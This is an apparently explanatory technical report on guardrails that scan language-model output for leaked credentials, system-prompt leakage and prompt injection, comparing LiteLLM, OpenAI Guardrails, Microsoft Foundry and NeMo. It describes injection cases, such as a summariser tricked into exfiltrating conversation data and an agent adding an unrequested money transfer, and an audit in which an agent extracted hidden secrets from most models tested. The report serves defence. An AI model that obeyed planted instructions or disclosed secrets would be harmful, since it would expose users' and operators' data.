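# Output guardrails that check language model responses for credentials, leaked instructions and injection

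## What an output check looks for and where it sits

An output check is software that reads a language model's response before it reaches a user or another system. It is one kind of guardrail, a check outside the main model that can pass, change or block the model's input or output. Developers who build customer-service assistants, document search tools or coding agents on language models often run several such checks, some for tone or factual accuracy. Security checks look for credentials, such as passwords and API keys (strings that a program uses to identify itself to another), and for text from the application's hidden instructions. They also look for signs of prompt injection, an attack in which text from a user, document or tool makes the model follow instructions that the developer did not authorise.

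### The path of one request

Suppose a shop runs an assistant on its website. The developer has written a system prompt, instructions that the application places before each customer's message and normally hides from the customer. It describes the assistant's role, the refund rules and the available tools, including one that looks up orders. A customer writes that a parcel has not arrived.

The application joins the system prompt, the customer's message and perhaps a few passages from the shop's help pages into one input. A check at this point can stop a hostile message before it reaches the model. The model then requests an order lookup. A check can inspect the order number and any other arguments before the tool runs, and it can inspect the result before it goes back to the model. When the model writes its reply, an output check can read it piece by piece as it appears or wait for the finished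 text. Once the customer has the reply, the shop can't take it back, but a check on the logs can still find a leak, and the shop can then revoke a leaked key.

LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, the documentation of an open-source gateway that relays requests from applications to model providers, names several of these stages. A `pre_call` check reads the input before the model starts. A `during_call` check reads the same input while the model is working, and the gateway holds the response until the check finishes. This shortens the customer's wait, but the shop may pay for a response that it then throws away. A `post_call` check runs after the model has finished and reads both input and output. With `logging_only`, the gateway scans the logged text in the background and changes nothing for the customer. A ruleset consists of the checks active at one stage, their thresholds and the action each takes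 when it fires. Many products store it in a configuration file.

A developer also has to decide which text a check reads at each stage. LiteLLM warns that a strict filter for prompt attacks can block a harmless request because some desktop applications send a long system prompt with it. The filter scans the system prompt too, and it looks for instructions, which are what a system prompt consists of. The gateway therefore has a setting to exclude the system prompt from the scan.

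### Credentials, instructions and injection

A credential is any string that grants access, such as an API key, access token, password or private key. In the shop's case, harm might begin when a developer pastes the key for the courier's tracking service into a tool description. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from a security-training company, describes a similar case in which an attacker extracts the key and uses it for their own purposes. A harmless reply can look much the same. For example, when a business customer asks how to connect to the shop's ordering system, the assistant might supply a code sample with `YOUR_API_KEY` where the customer's own key should go. Many tracking numbers also resemble credentials because they are long and look random, but they don't grant access to anything.

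Instruction leakage occurs when a response discloses the system prompt or information in it. SecureFlag describes a hypothetical support chatbot whose system prompt routes users with the tier code GOLD_42A to a premium handler and everyone else to a standard one. An attacker who gets the model to reveal this rule can pose as a high-tier customer. In contrast, a shop's assistant might explain that it deals with orders and returns but cannot give legal advice. That sentence may appear almost word for word in the system prompt, but the shop is happy for customers to know it. Shared wording alone is therefore poor evidence of harm, and a response without it can still be unsafe, because a loose paraphrase of the routing rule gives away as much as a copy.

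Checking a response for injection can mean two things. The first is looking for signs that the model obeyed planted instructions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of ten risks for language model applications. One entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, describes a tool that summarises websites. A website contains an instruction to gather sensitive content from the user's conversation, and the model encodes that content and sends it to an attacker's server. A check might catch this if the answer has little to do with the question or contains an unexpected web address with data attached. A harmless response can also contain the words of an attack. For example, a customer might paste in a suspicious email and ask whether the shop sent it, and the assistant might quote, without obeying, the email's instruction to disregard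 earlier instructions.

The second meaning is content that would attack whatever receives the response. A script in the reply may run in the customer's browser if the web page inserts the reply unchanged, though the same script is harmless as plain text in a programming lesson. If the application passes model-written SQL, the language of database commands, straight to its database, one bad command can delete every table. These attacks can happen whether or not anyone deceived the model, and most of the remedies OWASP recommends belong in the receiving program. The web page should encode the reply so that the browser displays a script without running it, and database code should use parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately. An output check that searches for dangerous code can back up these measures, but a developer who relied on it alone would have to foresee every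 form such code can take.

Planted instructions may ask the model for a script that attacks the recipient of its response, in which case both kinds of injection occur in one response. They still need different detectors. A check for obedience to planted instructions has to compare the response with the task the customer set, while a check for an attack on the recipient needs information about where the response is going.

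### Why a model repeats what it should keep secret

Instructing the model not to reveal its system prompt is the obvious alternative, but it protects less than one might expect because the model has to infer which parts of its input carry authority. Labels mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, but the model processes all of it as one stream of tokens (words and fragments of words). *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes the labels as conventions that are not backed by any separation in the architecture. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* points out that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Training a model to rank system instructions above user requests helps, but it can still fail.

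An audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, published in November 2026 under the project name NEVAN, covered 363 models from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models through one interface. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character string and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent directed by a human researcher then tried to obtain the string. In total, 296 models disclosed it, 50 did not, and the researchers could not test the other 17. The 50 include the newest Claude and GPT-6 models in the catalogue, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Somewhat older models from the same families, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, disclosed it.

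These counts are narrower than the paper's title may suggest. The audit counted a model as leaking after one disclosure in any conversation, so it gives no rate per conversation. The string had no stated meaning, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number. The authors make no claim about harmful content, and they say only that their own attempts failed on the 50 models. They counted only exact copies, so a model could have revealed the string in part or in encoded form and still be among the 50.

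The audit also did not include an output check, so it is unknown how many of the disclosures one would have stopped. It would probably have stopped a large share in this set-up, because every disclosure that counted was a verbatim copy, and an application that knows the string can search each response for it. Some products put random strings, called canary words, in the system prompt for this purpose. Real system prompts are harder to protect because a reworded version still reveals most of what is sensitive in them.

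The authors advise practitioners to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important behaviour outside the model, with output validation and deterministic checks. They also warn against letting a language model alone make a consequential decision, because the material it judges may contain an injection.

### OWASP's advice on secrets

OWASP had taken much the same position earlier in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, which advises developers to treat the system prompt neither as a secret nor as a security control, and to keep credentials and connection strings out of it. OWASP reasons that the wording of a prompt seldom does the damage itself. In one of its examples, the system prompt of a bank's chatbot gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. Learning the limit helps a customer little if the bank's own software enforces it, but a good deal if the bank relies on the model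 to enforce it. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application. It prefers having an independent system inspect the output to relying on an instruction in the prompt, because even a model trained against disclosure may not always comply.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in early August. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, System Prompt Leakage, seventh in 2025, is now called Hidden Context Exposure and ranks eighth. The new entry covers everything the application gives the model but hides from the user, including tool descriptions and policy text from a document store. The advice on secrets is the same but now applies to all of this hidden context. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced with the OWASP project, reports that developers should assume others can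 discover hidden context, keep credentials and tokens out of it, and never make it the only control on who may do what. The older names and numbers are still in use. DeepStrike, another security company, found OWASP's main web page still showing the 2025 entries in November 2026, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite the 2025 edition.

Sensitive Information Disclosure kept second place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes it as the exposure of confidential data through an unauthorised channel, typically after users have entered personal details, financial data or credentials that later surface in other interactions. Output checks matter here because a shop that follows all the advice about its system prompt can still leak a password that a customer typed into the chat last week, if the application stores and retrieves conversations.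 Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth, although its scope grew. According to Invicti, it now includes programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a response, which can leak data without anyone clicking.

The 2026 ranking also uses a new method. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. This incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, but the vote kept it first. OWASP attributes the low incident count to teams defending against prompt injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would be just as low if practitioners overrated the danger.

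### Counting the errors

An output check can wrongly flag a harmless response (a false positive) or let a real leak through (a missed leak, or false negative in statistics). Suppose the shop's check scans 10,000 responses, 100 of which contain a real leak.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real leak | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless response | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

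If a check flags 90 of 100 real leaks and 99 of 9,900 harmless responses, its recall (the share of real leaks it flags) is 90% and its false positive rate (the share of harmless responses it flags) is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are real leaks, is 90 of 189, or about 48%. So a check with a false positive rate of 1% can still be wrong about half the time when it flags a response.

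Precision depends heavily on how common leaks are. If only 10 responses in 10,000 contained one, the same check would catch 9 and raise about 100 false alarms. Its precision would drop to roughly 8%, even though its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. A vendor that tested it on 100 leaks and 100 harmless texts would see 90 real detections and 1 false alarm, and could advertise a precision of 99%. Comparing published precision figures therefore requires knowing what share of the test texts contained leaks.

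Many detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the check fires. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives. The number of false positives a shop can tolerate depends on what the check does when it fires. Blocking a harmless reply leaves the customer without an answer, while redaction replaces only the flagged part with a placeholder, so the customer may lose only an order number.

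### Stages and release environments

Software teams commonly keep separate copies of an application, called release environments, for development, for rehearsal (staging) and for customers (production). A stage, as used above, is instead a point in the handling of a single request, and a request passes through the same stages in every environment. The shop might run the same ruleset on the finished response in every environment, but have it block in staging and only log in production until the team knows how many good answers it would block.

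LiteLLM's `logging_only` mode suits such a trial. The gateway records each verdict, including those that would have blocked the response, and delivers the response regardless. Somebody still has to read the flagged responses to see which were real leaks, and a sample of the others to look for missed ones. By default, LiteLLM skips the scan of the response if the scan of the request hits an error or returns a verdict that would have blocked the request. The skipped responses include those to the requests that look most like attacks, so a team that estimates its leaks from these logs will probably count too few.

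## OpenAI Guardrails and Microsoft Foundry: assigning rules to stages

OpenAI Guardrails is an open-source library that wraps OpenAI's ordinary client, the code an application uses to send requests to a model. The developer replaces the ordinary client with the wrapped one and supplies a configuration file, and the library runs the checks in that file on every call. It also works with other companies' models if they accept the same request format. OpenAI still labelled the Python version a preview in November 2025.

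### A configuration file, line by line

According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a file can have up to three stages: preflight, input and output. A version for the shop's assistant might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "pre_flight": {
    "version": 1,
    "guardrails": [
      {"name": "Contains PII",
       "config": {"entities": ["CREDIT_CARD", "CVV"], "block": false}},
      {"name": "Prompt Injection Detection",
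       "config": {"confidence_threshold": 0.7, "model": "gpt-4.1-mini"}}
    ]
  },
  "input": {
    "version": 1,
    "guardrails": [
      {"name": "Moderation", "config": {"categories": ["hate", "harassment"]}}
    ]
  },
  "output": {
    "version": 1,
    "guardrails": [
      {"name": "Contains PII",
       "config": {"entities": ["CREDIT_CARD", "CVV"], "block": true}},
      {"name": "Prompt Injection Detection",
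       "config": {"confidence_threshold": 0.7, "model": "gpt-4.1-mini"}}
    ]
  }
}
```

The `pre_flight` checks finish before the model call starts. The personally identifiable information (PII) check here looks for payment card numbers and their security codes in the customer's message. With `block` set to `false`, it replaces each one with a placeholder and lets the message through. The injection check at this stage reads tool results.

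The `input` checks run while the model is working on its reply. The only one here sends the customer's message to OpenAI's moderation service, which looks for hate and harassment. The `output` checks read what the model has produced. The card number check appears again, this time set to block, and the injection check reads the tool calls the model has requested.

The `block` setting is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Contains PII* lists `false` as the default but tells developers to use `true` at the output stage, because masking does not work there. But the *Quickstart* sample file checks responses for email addresses and phone numbers without setting `block`. If both pages are accurate, a developer who copied the sample would have an output check that neither blocks responses nor reliably masks personal data. Asking the assistant to repeat a made-up phone number would reveal the problem.

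The same line can also behave differently in the library's Python and TypeScript versions. The Python version finds personal data with Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, while the TypeScript version uses its own text patterns. According to the TypeScript edition of OpenAI's *Contains PII*, one of those patterns treated any two capitalised words, such as "New York", as a person's name. At the preflight stage, this replaced ordinary words with placeholders before they reached the model. OpenAI removed the pattern from the defaults in version 0.2.0.

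### What parallel running saves and costs

Suppose a check takes one second and the model takes four. The customer waits five seconds if the check runs first, but only four if both start together. The drawback of starting them together, as with LiteLLM's `during_call` mode, is that the model's reply is wasted when the check fires. Arcjet, a security vendor, quotes the same caution from OpenAI's guide to its Agents SDK, a separate library for building agents. If the check fires on one request in a thousand, the shop wastes at most about 0.1% of its spending on the model and saves a second on every other request, which is usually worthwhile.

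However, a parallel check can't change the text the model receives. By the time it finds a password in a customer's message, the application has already sent the password to the model provider, so input redaction belongs in preflight. A slow parallel check is also a problem when an agent runs tools as soon as the model calls them, because the agent might issue a refund before the check finishes. The shop could move that check to preflight or check the refund request itself.

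After blocking a message, the application must also keep it out of the conversation history. OpenAI's sample code adds the customer's message and the reply to the history only after both have passed the guardrails. Otherwise the application would send the blocked message back to the model on every later turn.

### The prompt injection check

OpenAI's injection check uses a language model to judge whether the agent's actions fit what the user wanted. In one example from *Prompt Injection Detection*, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent requests both a weather lookup and a transfer of money to an unknown recipient. The check flags this before either tool runs. In another example, the weather tool returns the user's bank balance along with the temperature, and the check flags the result.

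The model writes tool calls, so they count as output. Tool results go through preflight because they are about to enter the next model call.

By default, the checking model reads up to ten turns of the conversation. It returns a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1, which the library compares with the developer's threshold. It can also explain its verdict, but OpenAI recommends turning explanations off in production because this cut the median delay by 40% on average in its tests. OpenAI intends the check to allow clumsy but reasonable actions, partial answers and refusals. This should reduce false alarms, but it probably also makes the check weaker against planted instructions that stay close to the user's task.

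This check might detect the leak if the website summariser in OWASP's example sent the private content out through a tool call. It does not inspect the written reply, so if the summariser put the content into a web address in its answer, a filter on web addresses at the output stage would have a better chance of catching it.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports a test on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. At a false positive rate of 1%, the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, had a recall of 98.6%. The newer version reports a test on 537 synthetic attacks and 1,046 conversations from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks placed in the data that agents' tools return. At the same false positive rate, the default model's recall was zero. The larger gpt-5 reached 58%, and the other two models tested also had a recall of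 zero.

The zeros have a lot to do with the small sample. Only 97 of the AgentDojo conversations are harmless, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 1.03%. The measure in effect allows no false alarms, and one harmless conversation that scores as high as the highest-scoring attacks brings recall down to zero. OpenAI also reports a precision of 99.86% for the default model at a recall of 95%, which implies one or two false alarms among the 97. On this test, the default model seems to catch about 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% to 2%. With so few harmless conversations, the true false positive rate could be a small fraction of 1% or as high as about 7%.

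The precision figure would not apply to a shop. Attacks outnumber harmless conversations by almost ten to one in the AgentDojo sample, so a check that flagged every conversation would have a precision of 91%. If a shop's assistant made 10,000 tool calls, 10 of them hostile, a check with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% to 2% would catch 9 or 10 attacks and raise 100 to 200 false alarms. The AgentDojo conversations also all use the same type of attack, so recall on other types may be quite different. However, OpenAI tested only models older than the GPT-6 family, and a newer one might do better.

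The default model took a median of 1.5 seconds per check, and gpt-5 took 4 seconds. The two versions of the page give identical timings for the models they share, so OpenAI probably did not measure them again. One order lookup triggers the check twice, on the call and on the result, so the customer would wait about three seconds longer with the default model.

When the check fires on a tool call or result, the library's agent wrapper rejects that item by default and lets the agent continue, so the agent can explain the problem to the user. A stricter setting, `block_on_tool_violations`, stops the run. The default suits the shop because after a false alarm on a lookup, the customer gets an apology and the conversation can continue.

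### Credential checks

The list of built-in checks in OpenAI's repository has no entry for credentials, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits the injection check. n8n and ByteChef, two tools for building automated workflows, document their credential checks in more detail. Each has a check with strict, balanced and permissive settings, which control how readily it treats a random-looking string as a key.

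ByteChef's *Secret Keys* recommends the permissive setting for text that legitimately contains long random identifiers. This setting suits the shop, whose replies contain many tracking numbers, and it still blocks keys in known provider formats. ByteChef also lets a developer scan strictly but skip code blocks that users paste for debugging. Skipping code blocks would be risky in an output check, because code samples are a likely place for a real key to appear.

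The name of a credential check does not show whether it scans requests, responses or both. LiteLLM's *Secret Detection/Redaction (Enterprise-only)* describes a check that runs in `pre_call` mode and removes keys from requests to the model. It protects a customer who pastes a key into the chat, but it does not catch a key that the model repeats from a document. The credential check in Bifrost, another gateway, scans both requests and responses. According to Bifrost's *Secrets Detection*, the check uses Gitleaks, an open-source credential scanner, and runs entirely inside the gateway, so the application does not have to send a suspected key to another company.

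### Microsoft Foundry's four intervention points

Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, organises its rules by the kind of text they check. It has four intervention points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Each rule, which Microsoft calls a control, specifies a risk, one or more intervention points at which to check for it, and an action to take when it is found. For example, a control might check tool responses for planted instructions and block any that contain them. Microsoft uses "guardrail" for a named collection of controls, which corresponds to a ruleset in this report.

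| Text to check | OpenAI Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Preflight or input | User input |
| Tool call, before the tool runs | Output | Tool call |
| Tool result, before the model reads it | Preflight | Tool response |
| Written reply | Output | Output |

OpenAI's scheme specifies when a check runs, so the developer can choose between a slower check that can change the message and a faster one that cannot. Foundry's scheme specifies what a check reads, which makes it easier to see from the configuration when tool results, for example, have no check. Foundry's tool call and tool response points matter most for agents, where a mistake can do damage before there is any reply to inspect. Microsoft introduced both points as previews in late 2025, and it generally advises against using preview features in production.

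Tool calls are worth checking even when there is no attack. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* gives the example of a coding agent that makes up a command and deletes files with it. TrueFoundry's gateway can run checks at much the same four points as Microsoft Foundry, and its credential check can run at any of them.

A check at a tool also needs the right information. Datadog, a monitoring company, has published sample code for an agent on Amazon's cloud in which the function that runs the tool receives only the current call's parameters, not the user's question or earlier messages. A check inside that function can look for a credential in the result, but it cannot judge whether the call fits the user's request, which OpenAI's injection check does. For this reason, Datadog's sample checks the tool's output.

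LiteLLM's modes work like OpenAI's stages, with `pre_call` corresponding to preflight, `during_call` to input and `post_call` to output. A sample file from LiteLLM has two entries for XecGuard, an outside service, because it applies different policies to the request and the response. In `pre_call` mode, XecGuard checks for attacks on the prompt and for attempts to override the system prompt. In `post_call` mode, it checks for harmful content and personal data, and compares the reply with the source material.

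### What a rule does when it fires

The mildest action is to log the event and deliver the text unchanged. A warning also delivers the text but tells someone about the problem. Warnings make sense when the person warned can judge the risk, as when an employee is about to paste a customer list into a chatbot. They make less sense for a leaked key in a public chat, because a warning would point an attacker to the key.

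When redacting, ByteChef's check replaces a key with a label for its type, such as `<GITHUB_PAT>` for a GitHub access token, so a code sample remains readable. Redaction works well for credentials because they have a clear beginning and end. A leaked refund rule, however, may be spread over several sentences, so removing only the one that matches the system prompt may leave the rest in place.

Blocking withholds the whole response. Amazon Bedrock lets developers choose between blocking and masking for sensitive information. If a response is blocked, the user sees a message the developer wrote in advance. AWS suggests blocking for applications such as answering general questions about public documents, where replies rarely need to contain personal data.

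A retry asks the model for another response. This can let the conversation continue after a false alarm or an accidental leak, but it gives a persistent leak more chances to get through. If an injection makes the model leak on every attempt and the check has a recall of 90%, the leak gets through 10% of the time without retries. With up to two retries, the figure rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³), assuming the check's misses are independent, because the check has to catch the leak three times in a row. Returning a fixed message after one failed retry limits this risk. Retries also depend on how the application delivers text. When a response is streamed to the user as the model writes it, Portkey, another gateway, does not retry or block based on output checks and leaves both to the application.

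SafeGPT, a research system from January 2026, blocks, warns or redacts depending on the level of risk. It screens both what employees send to a model and what the model returns. Graded actions suit a shop too, since a private key and a stray phone number need different responses. But they require more than one threshold, and the developer has to test each one.

A rule also needs an action for when the check itself breaks down. By default, OpenAI's library reports that a broken check did not fire, so the text passes. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", although it is less secure than returning an error. One of its examples of a breakdown is an invalid model name, so a typo in the configuration file could switch a check off while the results show no violations. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors` to `True` produces an error instead, so the application can withhold the response. LiteLLM's sample for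 XecGuard has a similar setting, `block_on_error`.

### From logging to blocking

A team can test its checks before any customer is involved by using OpenAI's evaluation tool, which runs every stage in a configuration file on examples labelled with the checks they should trigger. The shop's examples should include harmless texts that resemble leaks, such as tracking numbers, a code sample with a placeholder key and a suspicious email that a customer has quoted, because almost any check would look precise if tested on ordinary small talk.

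The team can then run the same file on live conversations without blocking. OpenAI's library blocks by default, by raising an error that the application has to handle. OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes a setting for individual calls, `suppress_tripwire=True`, which returns the response along with the verdicts. The application could use one configuration file for both staging and production, with this setting on in staging and off in production. To block on some rules and only log others, the application can check the verdicts in its own code.

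Mend, a software security company, offers a library with the same three stages but the opposite default. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, violations only produce a report unless the developer turns blocking on. Developers can set this for each rule in the configuration file, so they can easily change one rule at a time. If a developer forgets the setting, Mend's library lets leaks through and it may be a while before anyone notices, whereas with OpenAI's library, customers who did not get an answer will probably report the problem.

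Staging helps find mistakes in the file, but testers do not write like customers, so the team has to estimate the false positive rate by logging in production for a period. If a rule raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless responses, the team can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. (With no events in n trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.) A rule that produces a few false alarms a day may still be ready to redact, even if not to block.

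Logging does not always reproduce what blocking would do. In OpenAI's library, masking changes the text without triggering a tripwire, so suppressing tripwires would not stop it. A preflight rule that masks too much would still damage customers' messages during the trial. Cisco's guardrail proxy has an observe mode, which only logs, and an action mode, which blocks. According to Cisco, the checks that can interrupt a streamed response run only in action mode, so a trial in observe mode would not test them.

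Logs can also leak data. The result of OpenAI's check for personal data includes the values it found, so an application that logs the whole result stores a second copy of every card number detected. OpenAI advises developers not to keep blocked content, but a team still needs to tell real leaks from false alarms. Bifrost offers a compromise by redacting credentials only in the logs. The team could store the type of credential, the rule that fired and a masked version of the surrounding text.

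Once a team sets a rule to block, it should also reconsider what happens if the check itself fails. In that case, Datadog's sample code returns the text unchanged in detection-only mode and withholds it in enforcing mode. Withholding the text is sensible for credentials, but it means an outage at the checking service also stops the assistant.

### A ruleset for the shop's assistant

The following ruleset combines these choices and is not in any one product's format. The trial runs in production, after the team has tested the rules in staging.

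| Where | What the check looks for | During the trial | After the trial | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | Card numbers and credentials in the customer's message | Redact | Redact | The provider would receive them once the call starts |
| Alongside the model call | Abusive messages | Log | Block | The check does not need to change the text, and a late verdict wastes only one reply |
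| Refund request, before the tool runs | A refund that does not fit the conversation | Send to staff | Reject the request | A check on the reply would come after the payment |
| Order lookup result, before the model reads it | Planted instructions and credentials | Log | Withhold the result | The model has not yet had a chance to obey or repeat them |
| Finished reply | The shop's own keys, known key formats and the canary word | Block | Block | This covers leaks from any source, including the system prompt |
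| Finished reply | Other strings that look random | Log | Redact | Only here can the check see everything the customer would receive |

The check for known keys blocks from the first day because a harmless reply should almost never contain one of the shop's own keys or the canary word. It needs an exception for placeholders such as `YOUR_API_KEY`. The rule for random-looking strings needs the trial most, and it should recognise the courier's tracking number format before it redacts anything. Otherwise, it could hide a number that a customer asked for, and the assistant would fail at its main job.

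The checks on refunds and finished replies fail closed, but the abuse check lets messages through if it fails, because a rude message does little harm to an assistant. The refund software should also enforce its own limit on each payment, so that a missed injection can cost the shop only a known amount.

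## NeMo Guardrails: pattern rules for credential words and injected code

The shop's ruleset blocks replies that contain a known key format, so a developer has to specify that format. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from NVIDIA, lets developers do this with text patterns. The library sits between an application and its model, and NVIDIA calls each check a rail. Input rails check the user's message, retrieval rails check passages fetched from documents, execution rails cover tools, and output rails check the model's response. Dialog rails steer the conversation.

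A pattern check does not need a model. It is fast, takes little compute, and gives the same result on the same text every time. It also does not follow instructions planted in a response. However, it ignores the meaning of the text, so it flags some harmless responses and misses some harmful ones.

### A pattern for credential words

A regular expression is a formula for a set of strings. Ordinary letters stand for themselves, so `token` matches those five letters wherever they appear, even inside "tokens". Other characters have special meanings. A sample configuration in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide from a software company that distributes the library, contains this pattern:

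```
\b(password|secret|api[_-]?key|token)\b
```

The vertical bars separate four alternatives, and the parentheses group them. `[_-]` matches one underscore or hyphen, and the question mark makes it optional, so the third alternative covers `apikey`, `api_key` and `api-key`. The sample also turns on `case_insensitive`, so capitals make no difference.

`\b` matches a word boundary, the position between a word character and either a non-word character or the end of the text. Python, which runs these patterns, counts letters, digits and the underscore as word characters. According to a comment on the Python bug tracker issue *Description of '\w' behavior is vague in `re` documentation*, removing the underscore from the definition would break existing code.

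Red Hat applies the pattern to users' messages. In one of its tests, the check blocks the message "Here is my password for the system", although it contains no password. In the shop, the same rule would block every customer message that says "I forgot my password".

Suppose the shop applies the pattern to replies instead, and the assistant writes "You can reset your password under Settings". The software tries the pattern at each position and fails until it reaches the p of "password". There is a word boundary before the p, the next eight letters match the first alternative, and there is another word boundary after the d. The pattern matches, so the check blocks a harmless reply.

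Suppose the assistant leaks a key without a label, as in "Use k7Qm2vX9tLp4RzW8 to connect." This sentence contains none of the four words, so the pattern doesn't match and the key gets through.

The pattern can miss a credential even when it has a label. In `OPENAI_API_KEY=k7Qm2vX9tLp4RzW8`, the letters of `API_KEY` match the third alternative, but the pattern also requires a word boundary before them. There is none, because the A and the underscore before it are both word characters. The pattern misses `DB_PASSWORD` and `client_secret` for the same reason, and developers very often give credentials names like these. It also lets the placeholder `YOUR_API_KEY` through, which happens to be the right result.

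### A tighter rule and what it misses

A tighter rule could require a label, a separator and a value:

```
(password|secret|api[ _-]?key|token)\s*(=|:|is)\s*[a-z0-9_-]{16,}
```

`\s*` allows any amount of white space, including none. The last part requires at least 16 letters, digits, underscores or hyphens in a row. The pattern has no `\b` at the start, so a label can follow an underscore. `api[ _-]?key` now also allows a space between "api" and "key".

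| Reply | Real leak? | Red Hat's pattern | Tighter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can reset your password under Settings. | No | Flags | Passes |
| `OPENAI_API_KEY=k7Qm2vX9tLp4RzW8` | Yes | Misses | Flags |
| Your API key is k7Qm2vX9tLp4RzW8. | Yes | Misses | Flags |
| Use k7Qm2vX9tLp4RzW8 to connect. | Yes | Misses | Misses |
| `"api_key": "k7Qm2vX9tLp4RzW8"` | Yes | Flags | Misses |
| Here is the token you asked for: k7Qm2vX9tLp4RzW8 | Yes | Flags | Misses |
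| Your password is Sunny-Day7. | Yes | Flags | Misses |

The tighter rule catches two of these six leaks, compared with three for Red Hat's pattern, but it lets the assistant talk about passwords again.

Some of the misses are easy to fix. The rule misses the fifth reply because a quotation mark follows the label, so the developer can allow optional quotation marks. The rule should also allow optional backticks, since models often put keys in code formatting.

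Fixing the other misses would introduce new errors. Lowering the minimum length to eight would catch "Sunny-Day7", but the rule would then flag "Your password is incorrect". Requiring a digit in the value would solve that problem but miss some real keys, because about 6% of random 16-character strings of letters and digits contain no digit. For 40-character strings, the figure is below 0.1%. Allowing any words between the label and the value would catch the token in the sixth reply, but it would also flag a reply that mentions a password and then gives a long tracking number.

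Finding the bare key in the fourth reply requires a pattern for each provider's key format or a measure of how random a string looks, because a list of labels can't match a key that appears without one. The next section compares dedicated scanners that use these methods.

### Applying the rule to output

NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* also uses the credential words for input. Its output examples look for labels such as "confidential" and "internal use only". To check responses for credentials, the developer puts the pattern under `output` and adds the flow that runs it:

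```yaml
rails:
  config:
    regex_detection:
      output:
        patterns:
          - "(password|secret|api[ _-]?key|token)\\s*(=|:|is)\\s*[a-z0-9_-]{16,}"
        case_insensitive: true
  output:
    flows:
      - regex check output
```

Patterns are case-sensitive by default, so without the `case_insensitive` line the rule would miss `OPENAI_API_KEY` again. NVIDIA also tells developers to double the backslashes, because a single backslash has its own meaning in YAML, the format of the configuration file. With a single backslash, `\s` makes the file invalid, so the developer finds out at once. `\b` is worse because the file loads normally, but YAML reads `\b` as a backspace character and the rule never fires on ordinary text.

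When an output pattern matches, the library replaces the whole response with "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" rather than redacting the matched text. The check's result lists the patterns that matched, which helps with debugging, but it also includes the full text, so logs can leak data, as they can with OpenAI's check for personal data.

The library drops only the retrieved passages that match a pattern and gives the model the rest, so a help page with a key pasted into it would never reach the model. A developer can set separate patterns for each tool and limit a check to one argument, so that a request ID does not set off a rule meant for the query. NVIDIA's table of supported features shows that no single engine runs pattern checks on both retrieved passages and tools. The LLMRails engine checks retrieved passages, and the IORails engine checks tool calls and results.

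A team can test an output rule without calling a model. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the library's server has been able to check an assistant message against the output rails since version 0.24.0, so the team could send it the seven replies in the table. The same release fixed a problem where the server returned a pass if the requested checks could not run on the supplied messages. It now returns an error.

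### YARA rules for injected code

NeMo's injection detection looks for code that would attack whatever receives the response, not for signs that the model followed planted instructions. It uses YARA, a pattern-matching tool popular with malware researchers. Microsoft's *Hey Yara, find some vulnerabilities* (2023) explains that once researchers have identified a malicious pattern, they can easily write a YARA rule to find it in huge collections of files. Other products apply YARA rules to user prompts, and a later section covers tests of these.

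A YARA rule has a list of strings and a condition. NVIDIA's *Detecting Injection Attacks with Guardrails* gives a harmless example that rejects any response containing the word "ethernet":

```
rule reject_ethernet {
  strings:
    $string = "ethernet" nocase
  condition:
    $string
}
```

`nocase` makes the match ignore case, and the condition here requires only that the string appear. A more careful rule could name several strings and require two of them together. NeMo's pattern check for credential words has no such option, because it blocks when any one pattern matches.

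The library comes with rules for four classes of code. NVIDIA's *Agentic security* recommends each class for a different destination:

| Class | Name in the file | Where the response goes |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | `code` | Another function or a code interpreter |
| Database commands | `sqli` | A database query |
| Jinja template code | `template` | Jinja, a program that fills in templates and can evaluate expressions in them |
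| Scripts in Markdown or JavaScript | `xss` | A web page that displays the response directly |

The shop's assistant writes replies for a web page, so it needs only `xss`. NVIDIA's sample file turns on all four. The other three would add false alarms without protecting the shop, unless its application also passed replies to a database, template or interpreter.

### Why a coding assistant sets off the rules

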